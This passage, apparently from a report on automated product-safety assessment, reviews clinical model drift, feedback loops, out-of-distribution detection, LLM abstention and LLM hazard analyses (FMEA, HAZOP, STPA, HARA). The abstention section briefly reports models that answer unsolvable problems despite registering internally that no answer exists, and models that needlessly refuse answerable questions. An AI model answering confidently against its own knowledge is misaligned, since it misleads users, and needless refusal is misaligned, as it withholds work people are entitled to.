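Once the researchers removed everything after clinicians first acted, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Some of that drop may have occurred because a patient's record holds less information early in a stay. But Jenna Wiens, a co-author, suspected that the data encode clinicians' own suspicions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Epic replied that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model helped patients. A product-risk classifier could fail in the same way if its inputs included whether a reviewer had already asked a lawyer for advice. It would look accurate when tested on old files but add little when a new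 product first came in.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems that had all tuned it this way. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old version, running silently in the background, reached 0.65 to 0.84. Even on only the scores that came before clinicians had acted, the new version reached 0.80 to 0.90. So the old version's dependence on clinicians was a fault of its design rather than a limit on every model trained on hospital records.

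The new version still has problems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so the same score meant different things in different hospital systems. At those settings, staff would have to investigate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. The test labels also still depended on clinicians, because a case counted as sepsis only if somebody had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated were therefore labelled as not having it. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

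A model can also get worse over time at a single site. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) studied four AI systems that a large healthcare organisation had put into use and left unchanged. All four came to perform worse than they had in testing. Calibration often worsened first. A model is well calibrated if, among the cases it scores at 20%, about one in five turns out badly. The decline was more closely associated with changes in workflow, such as which data arrived and when, than with changes in the patients. The study doesn't name the systems and has a single author, so its findings need independent confirmation.

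The size of the loss varies a great deal. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared methods of building suicide-risk models. After eight years, two of them had lost more than 17% of their AUC relative to a freshly trained model, while a method designed to resist drift had lost under 8%. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* found that a live model of deaths after surgery declined only modestly. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, an admissions model ran for six simulated years without retraining. Its AUC held up, at 0.875 against 0.860 in training, but its average error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. This kind of drift might do little damage to a company that uses such scores only to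 decide which projects to review first, but it would do far more to one that approves everything below a fixed score.

### How a model's decisions shape its later training data

Once a model is in use, it begins to influence its own future training data. Suppose a company reviews 1,800 projects a month, lets a classifier decide 90% of them, and retrains it on every decision. In a year the classifier adds 19,440 labels and people add 2,160. Measured agreement between the model and the recorded decisions will probably rise, whether or not the decisions are good, because the company is largely comparing the model with itself.

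Using harms as labels does not remove the problem, because a wrongly approved product may cause an accident that provides a correction, but nothing happens that could expose a wrong rejection. Looking for harms selectively can have a similar effect. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes how an algorithm that allocates police patrols can keep sending them to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rate, when it is retrained on the crimes that police observe. Similarly, a company that investigates complaints only about products its model has flagged would find most of its harms among those products.

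Good warnings distort the data too. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors treat the patient, the fall doesn't happen, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Suppose a classifier similarly flags 100 phone-controlled heaters, 20 of which would have caused fires, and engineers add a cut-off switch that prevents 18 of them. The records now show two fires in 100. A model retrained on those records learns a risk of 2% and may stop flagging such heaters. If it does, and engineers add the switch only to flagged products, new heaters won't have the switch and the fires will return.

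*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that retraining on data shaped by past decisions can remove useful signals, and lists this as an unsolved problem. Scotland's health service faced it when replacing a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions, because family doctors could already see the old version's scores and act on them, as *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains. A product company can limit the damage by recording which safeguards it added and whether a person or the model made each decision. If the model's inputs include whether a heater has a cut-off switch, it may be able to learn that heaters without one are dangerous.

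Checking a deployed model's accuracy will not always reveal harm either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can remain accurate after deployment because people act on its predictions in ways that make them come true. If a company stopped spending on safety for a product line its model had rated hopeless, the resulting accidents would make the rating look correct.

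### Consistency, precedents and the delay before retraining

Using a model to repeat past decisions can make assessments more consistent. Human reviewers differ, so a product's approval can depend on who reviews it. A fixed classifier returns the same score for the same form every time, which makes its errors easier to find and to correct everywhere at once. But this consistency also spreads a mistake across every product. And it removes the disagreement between reviewers that could have shown what happens to products a strict reviewer would reject but a lenient one would approve.

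A model trained on twenty years of files could also draw on precedents from before any current reviewer joined the company, but training does little to make it learn the rare ones. A single accident among 1,000 cases has one-thousandth of the weight in the average loss, so a classifier can ignore it with almost no effect on that average. Developers can give rare accidents more weight, but letting reviewers search the old files directly may be a safer way to recover a case that happened once.

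The most important reply to the critics is that a company can retrain its model after a new harm is discovered. Retraining works for familiar outcomes. In the simulation of hospital admissions, retraining every six months raised the AUC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave no further gain. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, simulated the use of a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals, and found that updating it whenever the incoming data changed improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. But both models predicted events that hospitals already recorded. Before a company can retrain a model to predict a new kind of harm, somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to the product, and create a label for it.

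Suppose the manufacturer's 950 approvals were spread evenly over five years, so that it launched six of the 30 harmful products each year. If each harm takes a year to come to light and the developers want 12 examples before they retrain, they will have to wait about three years, by which time the company will have launched 18 harmful products. The developers also have to add a question about remote starting to the form, and someone has to go back through the old files to answer it.

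A person can write a rule from a single example. The first fire would be discovered after about 14 months, with seven harmful products on the market, and a rule requiring a cut-off switch could then apply to the next product. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* makes the same comparison for drug safety alerts. Staff can update a rule-based system by hand, while a learning system has no earlier data on the new situation to retrain on. Both updating a rule and retraining a model have to wait until somebody links a fire to the remote start, which may be difficult if the fire destroyed the machine.

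## Can a model tell that a case is unlike those it learned from?

Companies add a new rule or retrain a model only after the first accident. They would do better to notice an unfamiliar product before launch and give it to a person. Meta's promise to send novel cases to experts depends on noticing them. Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is an attempt to automate this.

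To detect unfamiliar cases, software gives each case a score that should rise as the case becomes less like the training data. The developers score some familiar cases that the model did not train on, then use those scores to choose a threshold. With 1,000 such cases, they might set it just below the 50 highest scores, which means accepting false alarms on about 5% of familiar cases. The software then flags every later case that scores above the threshold.

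A company can set the detector's threshold and measure its false-alarm rate using only familiar cases, which any established company has. Measuring what share of new cases the detector will catch requires a representative set of new cases, and a company that had one would hardly need the detector. Companies therefore have to guess that share, usually from tests on some other kind of novelty.

### Three scores and their errors

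The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. A classifier that grades products as low, medium or high risk computes a number, z, for each grade and converts the numbers into probabilities:

p(grade k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these probabilities is the model's confidence, and the detector flags cases in which it is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that low confidence means only that the model cannot choose between its categories. The detector would flag an ordinary heater on the border between low and medium risk, even though the company has sold dozens like it. The opposite error, missing an unfamiliar case, is worse. A classifier that has learned only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane shares the features it uses to tell dogs from cats.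 *CORE* (2026) calls this a blind spot of all scores of this type, because they use only the information that bears on the model's choice of category.

A second kind of score measures distance. Before it gives an answer, a neural network converts each case x into a long list of numbers, its internal features e(x). The developers compute the average features μ for every category c, along with a matrix Σ that records how the features vary together. The usual measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is then the distance to the nearest category:

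d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to a difference of a kind that known cases rarely show.

A network can miss what makes a new case different because it learns only the features that help with its own task. Li and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The distance score reached an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training task had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. In a test with larger networks, they trained a separate classifier on the features of both known and new images. Even with the new images, which a real detector could not have in advance, this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder sets.

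They also found that many of the features interfere with detection. Keeping only the features most useful for detecting a particular set of new images raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but those features made detection worse on other sets. A developer would have to know what kind of novelty to expect before choosing which features to keep. In product safety, a model can predict reviewers' grades without tracking whether the owner is in the room if that never affected a grade.

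The third approach is to train a generative model, which estimates how probable any input is, and flag the improbable inputs. This seems more direct, because the model represents the data themselves instead of the boundaries between categories.

### Foreign images that look more likely than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested that idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and got a result they called unintuitive. They trained one model on small pictures of clothing and another on photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the probability each model assigned to other images. The table gives the averages in bits per dimension, where a lower number means the model assigned the images a higher probability.

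| Model trained on | Its training images | Unseen images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| Animals and vehicles | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

Both models assigned higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar images than to their training images, so a detector that flagged unlikely inputs would have flagged the dogs instead of the house numbers. The same happened with two other types of generative model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to images of animals and vehicles.

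One explanation is that the most probable input may not be typical. Suppose a review form has 100 yes/no questions, and 75% of products get a "yes" on each one, independently of the others. The most probable form has 100 yeses, but fewer than one product in a trillion would have that form. Nearly all real forms have about 75. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes flagging inputs whose probability is either unusually high or unusually low. This worked in many of the problem cases, though the results varied drastically with the type of model.

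*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) rejects that explanation because it implies that images of house numbers belong to the distribution of animal and vehicle photographs and are just very rare there. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from that distribution, however long they sampled. The paper concludes that the models are wrong about such images, and it shows how small the error can be. Suppose there are a million possible known images, each with a true probability of one in a million, and 10,000 foreign images with a true probability of zero. If the model wrongly gives the foreign images 1% of the total probability, spread evenly, each gets 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, while each known image gets 0.99 in a million. The model would produce a known image 99 times out of 100, yet it would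 rate every foreign image as more likely than any known one. With only 100 foreign images, an error of 0.01% is enough.

A generative model can produce realistic examples and still be useless for detecting cases unlike those it learned from. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* found that normalizing flows, a common type of generative model, learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what the picture shows.

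### What the theorems assume

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector can do better than guessing on every kind of novelty. A detector reduces each case to one number, and cases can differ in ways that leave that number unchanged. For example, products might vary in two measurements and be scored by their distance from the average product. If the measurements of new products all fell on one diagonal, but at the usual range of distances, the new products would get the same scores as the old ones. A different score could detect these products but would miss other kinds of novelty. The proof covers only detectors that judge one case at a time, so a detector that examines a whole batch might still notice the diagonal.

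Even if no detector works against every kind of new case, some might work against a limited range. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines the conditions under which this is possible. Its theorems assume that the detector trains only on labelled known cases, that known cases in later use follow the same distribution as those in training, and that new cases make up some unknown share of what arrives. Detection is "learnable" if a single algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available rule, for every permitted pairing of known and new cases, as the number of training examples grows without limit.

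No algorithm can tell new cases from known ones for every possible pairing of the two. This result assumes that the available rules include some that are nearly perfect on known cases and others that are nearly perfect on new cases. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input could belong to a known case or a new one. Flagging such inputs as new causes errors on known cases, while accepting them causes errors on new ones. The best compromise depends on how common new cases are, which cannot be learned from the known examples.

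Ruling out overlap is not enough to make detection learnable. For a standard neural network, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. When the developers have a limited number of known datasets, detection is learnable if and only if one rule is nearly the best available both for the known cases and for every permitted kind of new case. Under further conditions, detection is also learnable when some minimum distance separates the new cases from the known ones. Fang and colleagues leave open the question of detecting new cases that closely resemble known ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), a later version of the work, adapts the theory to the measures that experimenters commonly use.

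In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disprove a conjecture in the 2022 paper and strengthen part of the earlier negative findings. They show that even when new and known cases don't overlap, detection can remain impossible without a limit set in advance on how many examples the learner may need. But they find more reason for optimism when every new case lies more than a distance τ from all known ones. A detector can then accept whatever falls within τ of an example it has seen and flag the rest. It will never accept a new case, and its false alarms will become rarer as it sees more examples.

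For example, a review form with 30 yes/no questions has just over a billion possible sets of answers. Because that number is finite, the favourable theorem could apply. But a company with 1,000 old reviews has seen almost none of those sets, and the theorem guarantees success only as the number of examples grows without limit. The theorem also requires that no new hazard ever produces the same answers as a familiar product. The phone-controlled dehumidifier breaks that condition if the form records only whether a product has a radio link, because older models had one too.

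### New cases that resemble old ones

Experiments support the theory that detection depends mostly on how closely a new case resembles the known ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a detector whose known cases were small photographs of 100 kinds of object. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the detector wrongly accepted 0.01% of handwritten digits, but 60.10% of photographs from a similar collection with different categories. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls new cases that closely resemble known ones the hardest to detect and the most relevant to safety. It also warns that a test score can mislead if the supposedly new category was in the training data.

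The hardest recent test uses images that people had mistaken for something familiar. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched the test images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, for those that later checkers could not place in any category. They kept 655 that clearly show something outside all 1,000. One is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that the original labels call an electric ray. When detectors were set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar images as new, the best detector built on an ordinary classifier accepted 64.4% of the new images as familiar. The weakest of the eight classifiers accepted 80.2%, even with its best detector. No combination of model and detector accepted fewer than 51%, including those built on models that link images to text.

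Rozumnyi and colleagues chose these images because they are hard, so 64.4% is not an estimate for novelty in general. It may still be a fair warning for product reviews, since a product team would also overlook a new product that resembles an old one. Bigger models help somewhat, as the 64.4% came from a far larger network than the 80.2%, with much more varied training. But Li and colleagues argue that scaling cannot remove the underlying error, because a larger classifier still learns to separate its own categories.

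Very strange inputs are generally easier to detect, but *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that some detectors can miss them too. It adds that researchers developed most methods on everyday photographs. Review forms and design documents differ greatly from photographs, so a detector's rank on photographs may be a poor guide to how useful it is to a safety team.

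### When language models should decline to answer

An LLM could in principle say that it doesn't know enough to assess a product, instead of giving a score. Researchers call this abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 LLMs on 20 datasets, with questions that had no known answer, left out a necessary detail or rested on a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Careful instructions helped but did not solve the problem.

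Companies have since replaced the models in that test, so its figures may be out of date. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studied how often newer models invent software packages that do not exist. In April 2026, the five models it tested, all released within the previous seven months, refused between 1.27% and 31.51% of requests. Refusal rates therefore vary widely among recent models, but these figures don't show whether the models refused the right requests. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models declined questions they could have answered and confidently answered questions that nobody could. It proposes measuring how often a model abstains or hedges on questions at the edge of its knowledge, and how often it avoids making an unqualified false statement. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both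 measures, so a company would also have to count needless refusals.

The failure may come partly from what models learn to output rather than from a lack of information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution, but answer it anyway. "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations", a *Nature* paper cited in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), gives a likely cause in its title. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero. Developers can change that scoring, so models' tendency to answer when they should abstain is probably not permanent.

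An LLM that got better at declining questions it can't answer could still miss hazards in a risk assessment. *EARS* (2026) notes that the standard tests of abstention fix in advance which questions have answers, and that their artificially altered questions may not resemble real requests. "What are the hazards of this dehumidifier?" always has an answer, so an LLM can correctly list ten recorded hazards and omit the eleventh without ever facing a question it should decline. A company might do better to give the LLM its old files and ask how the new product differs from everything in them. This comparison doesn't depend on the LLM judging its own ignorance, and the answer could be specific, such as that every earlier machine had a person standing next to it when it started.

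### Twenty new cases in 10,000 reviews

When new kinds of cases are rare, even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company carries out 10,000 reviews, about as many as Meta does in five and a half months, and 20 of them involve something truly new. A detector that catches 95% of the new cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would catch 19 of the 20, but it would also flag 499 of the other 9,980. Under 4% of its 518 flags would be correct.

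The second row of this table uses the same false-alarm rate and a catch rate of 35.6%, which is that of the best ordinary classifier on the ImageNet test.

| Detector | New cases caught | New cases missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% | 19 | 1 | 499 | 3.7% |
| Catches 35.6% | about 7 | about 13 | 499 | 1.4% |

Even the weaker detector finds several times as many new cases as a random audit of the same size, since a random sample of 518 reviews would contain about one. If experts need two hours for each flag, they would spend 1,036 hours checking the better detector's flags, or about 55 hours for each of the 19 new cases it catches. That could be worthwhile if one of those cases is a house fire.

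The false alarms are harder on the reviewers, who would see about 26 of them for every correct flag. A reviewer who has cleared 26 harmless products in a row may not check the next one carefully. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.19% with no drop in the catch rate. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also causes the model to miss more new cases.

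Misses are far more serious when people review only flagged cases, because no one looks at the rest. With the weaker detector, the process would automatically approve 13 of the 20 new cases, the ones that most resemble ordinary products. The company would see 506 flags and seven finds in its records, but no sign of the 13 misses.

The company also would not know that the true number was 20. If 200 of the 10,000 reviews were new, the better detector would catch 190 with 490 false alarms, and 28% of its flags would be right. A low share of correct flags can mean that the detector is poor, that new cases are rare, or that reviewers fail to recognise new hazards. Only having a person fully review some unflagged cases can help tell these explanations apart, and when new cases are so rare, the person would have to review a great many.

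### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A safety team wants to find dangerous cases, but these methods look for new ones. An oddly shaped dehumidifier can get a high novelty score and be perfectly safe, while one that looks like every other model might have a cheap motor that overheats and burns a house down. Whether a product is dangerous doesn't depend on what was in the training data, so a detector could identify every new case without helping the company find the dangerous ones.

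A product's novelty score falls as the product becomes common, whether or not anyone has discovered what it does. In 1930, a novelty detector might well have flagged CFC refrigerants as new chemicals, but the safety checks of the day would still have passed them. By 1970, CFCs were among the most familiar substances in the industry, so the detector would not have flagged them, although the harm to the ozone layer was growing.

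A high score does indicate that a model's answer may be unreliable. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, found that classifiers tend to make errors on cases whose internal features are improbable. If a risk classifier grades an unfamiliar product as "low", a high score is a good reason to disregard the grade and ask a person. Some methods also show which part of a case is unusual. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used a generative model to mark the part of a scan that had caused another model to fail at outlining the liver. A marked region is more useful to a reviewer than a score alone, but the reviewer still has to judge whether it matters.

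Recombined hazards are the hardest for this approach to detect. A detector that checked each answer on the form separately would miss them, as routing by written rules does, because each answer is ordinary. If it checked whole combinations instead, nearly every new product would be a combination the company has never seen, because there are over a billion possible sets of answers and only a thousand on file. Nearly all of these new combinations are harmless. The detector would have to flag almost everything or ignore most of the differences, and nothing in the training data shows which differences can start a fire. The phone-controlled dehumidifier is dangerous because a start signal can reach it while laundry covers its vent, and somebody has to think through that sequence of events to find the danger.

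## How well do language models carry out standard hazard analyses?

FMEA, HAZOP and STPA are structured methods for working out how a product could cause harm, and since 2023 researchers have asked LLMs to carry out all three. Most of the tests used models from 2023 to 2025 that companies have since replaced, so their results are partly out of date. A test from September 2026 covers newer models, but only for one kind of car fault. Both older and newer models have usually been better at listing hazards than at judging how likely and how severe they are.

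### ChatGPT and six household products

Collier and colleagues picked six products with known dangers from a database of 8,753 American recalls: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry-erase boards and bath toys. On 4 November 2023 they gave ChatGPT 3.5 the same six prompts for each product. The first asked for failure modes, the second for an FMEA table based on them, and the others for safeguards and for advice to designers, users and regulators. Thirteen product-safety professionals then rated the answers on a five-point scale from "poor" to "excellent". They returned 24 assessments, none for the bath toys.

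Experts rated the lists of failure modes as good or better for completeness in about 79% of assessments, and for accuracy in about 71%. These are impressions from a small group, and a hazard that both the model and the expert missed would not have lowered the rating. Still, the experts were often surprised by how many failure modes the model produced.

They also found that the model mixed up failure modes with their causes and effects. For instance, it listed strangulation as a failure mode of window blinds. Strangulation is the injury, and the failure is that the cord doesn't give way when a child is caught in it. The difference matters because a designer can change the cord. Some of the model's suggestions were also impractical, such as building eye protection into a hammer.

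One expert complained that the model had overlooked the pressure vessel of a fire extinguisher, a part so critical that outside inspectors check it regularly. In a later comparison, however, the researchers reported that ChatGPT 3.5 had listed both leaks and explosions of the vessel. The expert may have meant that the model overlooked specific kinds of damage to vessels, which the same comment also mentions.

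For that comparison, Collier and colleagues ran the same prompts on three other systems and recorded which failure modes each reported. The table counts the failure modes they accepted as valid, even when a system left out a score or an injury.

| Product | Valid failure modes | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4 | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire extinguisher | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Bath toy | 11 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
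| Dehumidifier | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Hammer | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Window blind | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Dry-erase board | 9 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| All six | 46 | 31 | 32 | 28 | 18 |

No system was best on every product. ChatGPT 4 missed three dehumidifier hazards that the older ChatGPT 3.5 listed, including hot surfaces and spilled water, but it was the only one to mention that a child could choke on the cap of a whiteboard marker. Together the four systems named 45 of the 46 hazards on the researchers' list. The researchers probably compiled that list largely from the systems' own answers, so the systems may have missed many real hazards.

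The best system left out 14 of the 46, although these are ordinary products with long recall histories and even EPIC's critics of AI assessment accept that a model can repeat what is on record. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a single model. Collier and colleagues suggest combining several models' answers, but they found that merging the lists by hand took a lot of work.

### A worksheet that only looks right

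Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the harder task of producing a complete HAZOP worksheet, dozens of pages long, without human help. Each model received a standard prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, an engineer's drawing of the pipes, valves and sensors in a plant.

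The researchers compared the results with a worksheet that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% on similarity, measured by F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

But when the researchers looked at whether the scenarios made sense, they found that only 19% to 37% were valid.

Both results can be true because HAZOP worksheets are repetitive. Worksheets for the same plant share guide words, equipment names and stock phrases, while a few words in each row determine whether the scenario could happen. Suppose an expert writes, "Blocked vent reduces airflow, so the motor overheats," and a model writes, "Blocked vent increases airflow, so the motor overheats." Seven of the eight words match, so a simple word-matching measure gives a precision, recall and F1 of 87.5%, even though the model's scenario is physically impossible. A measure that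 compares meanings could also score the pair highly, since both sentences are about vents, airflow and hot motors.

Text similarity can also understate agreement when two analysts describe the same hazard in different words. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared STPA analyses by different models. For most parts of the analysis, the match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points lower when measured by wording than by meaning. A company that chose a model by how closely its text matched old worksheets could therefore reject a good analysis and accept a bad one.

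The share of valid scenarios also determines how much work a draft saves. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. Even if 37% of them were valid, an expert would have to read all 34 to keep about 13. Llama produced a worksheet for about one cent, so nearly all the cost of using such drafts would be the expert's time.

The safeguards in these worksheets leaned heavily towards procedures, which only work if people follow them. Safety engineers generally prefer to design a hazard out, then to add a guard, and only then to rely on warnings and training. Not all LLM output has this bias. Of 114 safeguards that ChatGPT suggested for household products, Collier and colleagues classed 63 as removing the hazard, 17 as guards and 34 as warnings or training. But some of the 63 may have been as impractical as the hammer with eye protection.

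### Asking for STPA all at once or step by step

In STPA, the way people question the model makes a large difference. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's work with published expert analyses of two systems, an automatic emergency brake for cars and a network that manages electricity demand. They tried three arrangements:

- They asked for the whole analysis at once.
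- They asked for one step at a time, without examining the answers.
- They asked for one step at a time, and experts studied each answer before writing the next question.

When ChatGPT did the whole analysis at once, it missed some of the unsafe commands that experts had listed for both systems. Both step-by-step arrangements found every command the experts had listed, as well as new ones. The arrangement with expert involvement added the most, but also took the most time and skill.

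Matching the expert lists was easier than it sounds. For braking, the published analysis has only four unsafe commands: no braking, braking when there is no risk of a collision, braking too late, and braking for too long or too short a time. These follow the method's standard categories almost word for word, so a model that knows the categories could reproduce them without understanding much about brakes. The expert analyses were also already published. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* that public test cases may have been in models' training data, in which case a good score could reflect the repetition that critics describe.

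Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Assist In Hazard Analysis?*, tried a less structured approach, in which an analyst chats with an LLM about what might cause a hazard. Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, instead had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone on STPA and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which is used to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers, but neither model considered the system as a whole or built on its own earlier answers. Failing to build on earlier answers undermines STPA in particular, because a command counts as unsafe only if it can lead to one of the hazards listed at the start.

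Models also miss hazards in scientific laboratories. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* reports results for 19 models on LabSafety Bench, which has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. No model exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Commercial models did well on the multiple-choice questions but had no clear advantage when they had to write their own answers. Product assessors also have to identify hazards without a list of options to choose from.

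### Newer models and a car that accelerates by itself

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used 3,000 hazard analyses that certified engineers had produced for real car projects, and kept 1,000 of them for the test. The analyses follow the car industry's method, hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), so the results don't transfer directly to FMEA, HAZOP or STPA. All the cases concern one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force when it should not, but the road, weather, visibility, speeds and people nearby vary.

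The models first had to describe the hazardous event, its physical consequence and the people at risk. Another LLM compared their answers with the engineers' and scored them from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these scores to a scale from 0 to 1. On a sample of 180 outputs, the LLM's scores closely tracked those of certified engineers.

With three solved cases in the prompt, every model scored at least 0.956 for naming the people at risk. This was easy because the case description already listed the other road users and whether the car had a driver. The best score for describing the chain of events from the malfunction to the accident was 0.200, or about 1.8 on the original scale. The models often left out a curve, a slippery surface or the distance to the next car. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle that had been 33 metres ahead, while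 the model described a car on a straight road hitting the vehicle in front. The missing facts affect whether the driver has time to brake.

Part of the low score may be due to a flaw in the test. The scenario printed in the paper for that case doesn't mention a slope, so the model may have lost marks for omitting a fact it wasn't given. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible descriptions of hazards, but the models' scores for the chain of events suggest that, as with the HAZOP worksheets, plausible descriptions often differ from what the experts had in mind.

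### Estimating likelihood and severity

The same experts who liked ChatGPT's failure modes were much less impressed by the numbers in its FMEA tables.

| What the experts rated | Good or better | Average out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of failure modes | 79% | 3.38 |
| Accuracy of failure modes | 71% | 3.25 |
| Severity scores | 46% | 2.58 |
| Likelihood scores | 30% | 2.35 |
| Detection scores | 35% | 2.30 |

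ChatGPT gave different severity scores to hazards that all ended in strangulation. It scored the severity of a flood from a dehumidifier at only 5, although one expert said the flood could damage the whole house. It also gave no reasons for its scores. Scoring errors carry through to the priority number. Scoring a hazard's likelihood as 6 instead of 3 doubles that number, so the team may deal with the hazard before a more serious one.

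Likelihood may be especially hard to learn from text. A model can list a burst hose as a hazard if its training text mentions that hoses burst. Estimating how often they burst also requires data on how many hoses are in use and for how long, and people rarely write about a hose that works. One expert thought that ChatGPT had rated every hazard towards the high end of likely, as one would expect if its training text were mostly about accidents. Missing data on likelihood can't be the whole explanation, because severity scores were also weak and accident reports usually describe injuries.

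Other LLMs have this problem too. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of research on automating FMEA, lists inconsistent scoring of severity, occurrence and detection as a limitation of LLMs, and says that people need to validate the results.

SAFARI shows the same weakness in models from 2026. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, engineers grade how severe the harm would be, how often the driving situation arises, and whether the driver or others could avoid the harm. A fixed table converts these three grades into a safety class, so the difficulty lies entirely in choosing the grades. The lowest class, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and classes A to D require increasingly strict safety measures.

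Wu and colleagues scored the classes with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 0.261 out of 1. The researchers also wrote a simple program with a few fixed rules, one of which gave the top severity grade whenever a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. The program scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. It beat 13 of the 18 at judging whether people could avoid the harm.

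That grade, called controllability, caused many of the errors. In one case, a car was slowing down at 40 km/h when somebody crossed the road 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that the driver could easily avoid a collision, which led to class B. A model got the other two grades right but rated the situation as the hardest to control, which led to class D.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning often made their classifications worse. Among cases that the engineers had placed in classes A to C, the share that the models wrongly placed in QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. In class C, the most serious in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Yet one model's overall accuracy rose from 23.7% to 53.3%, the best result of all, probably because QM is the most common class and choosing it more often raises accuracy.

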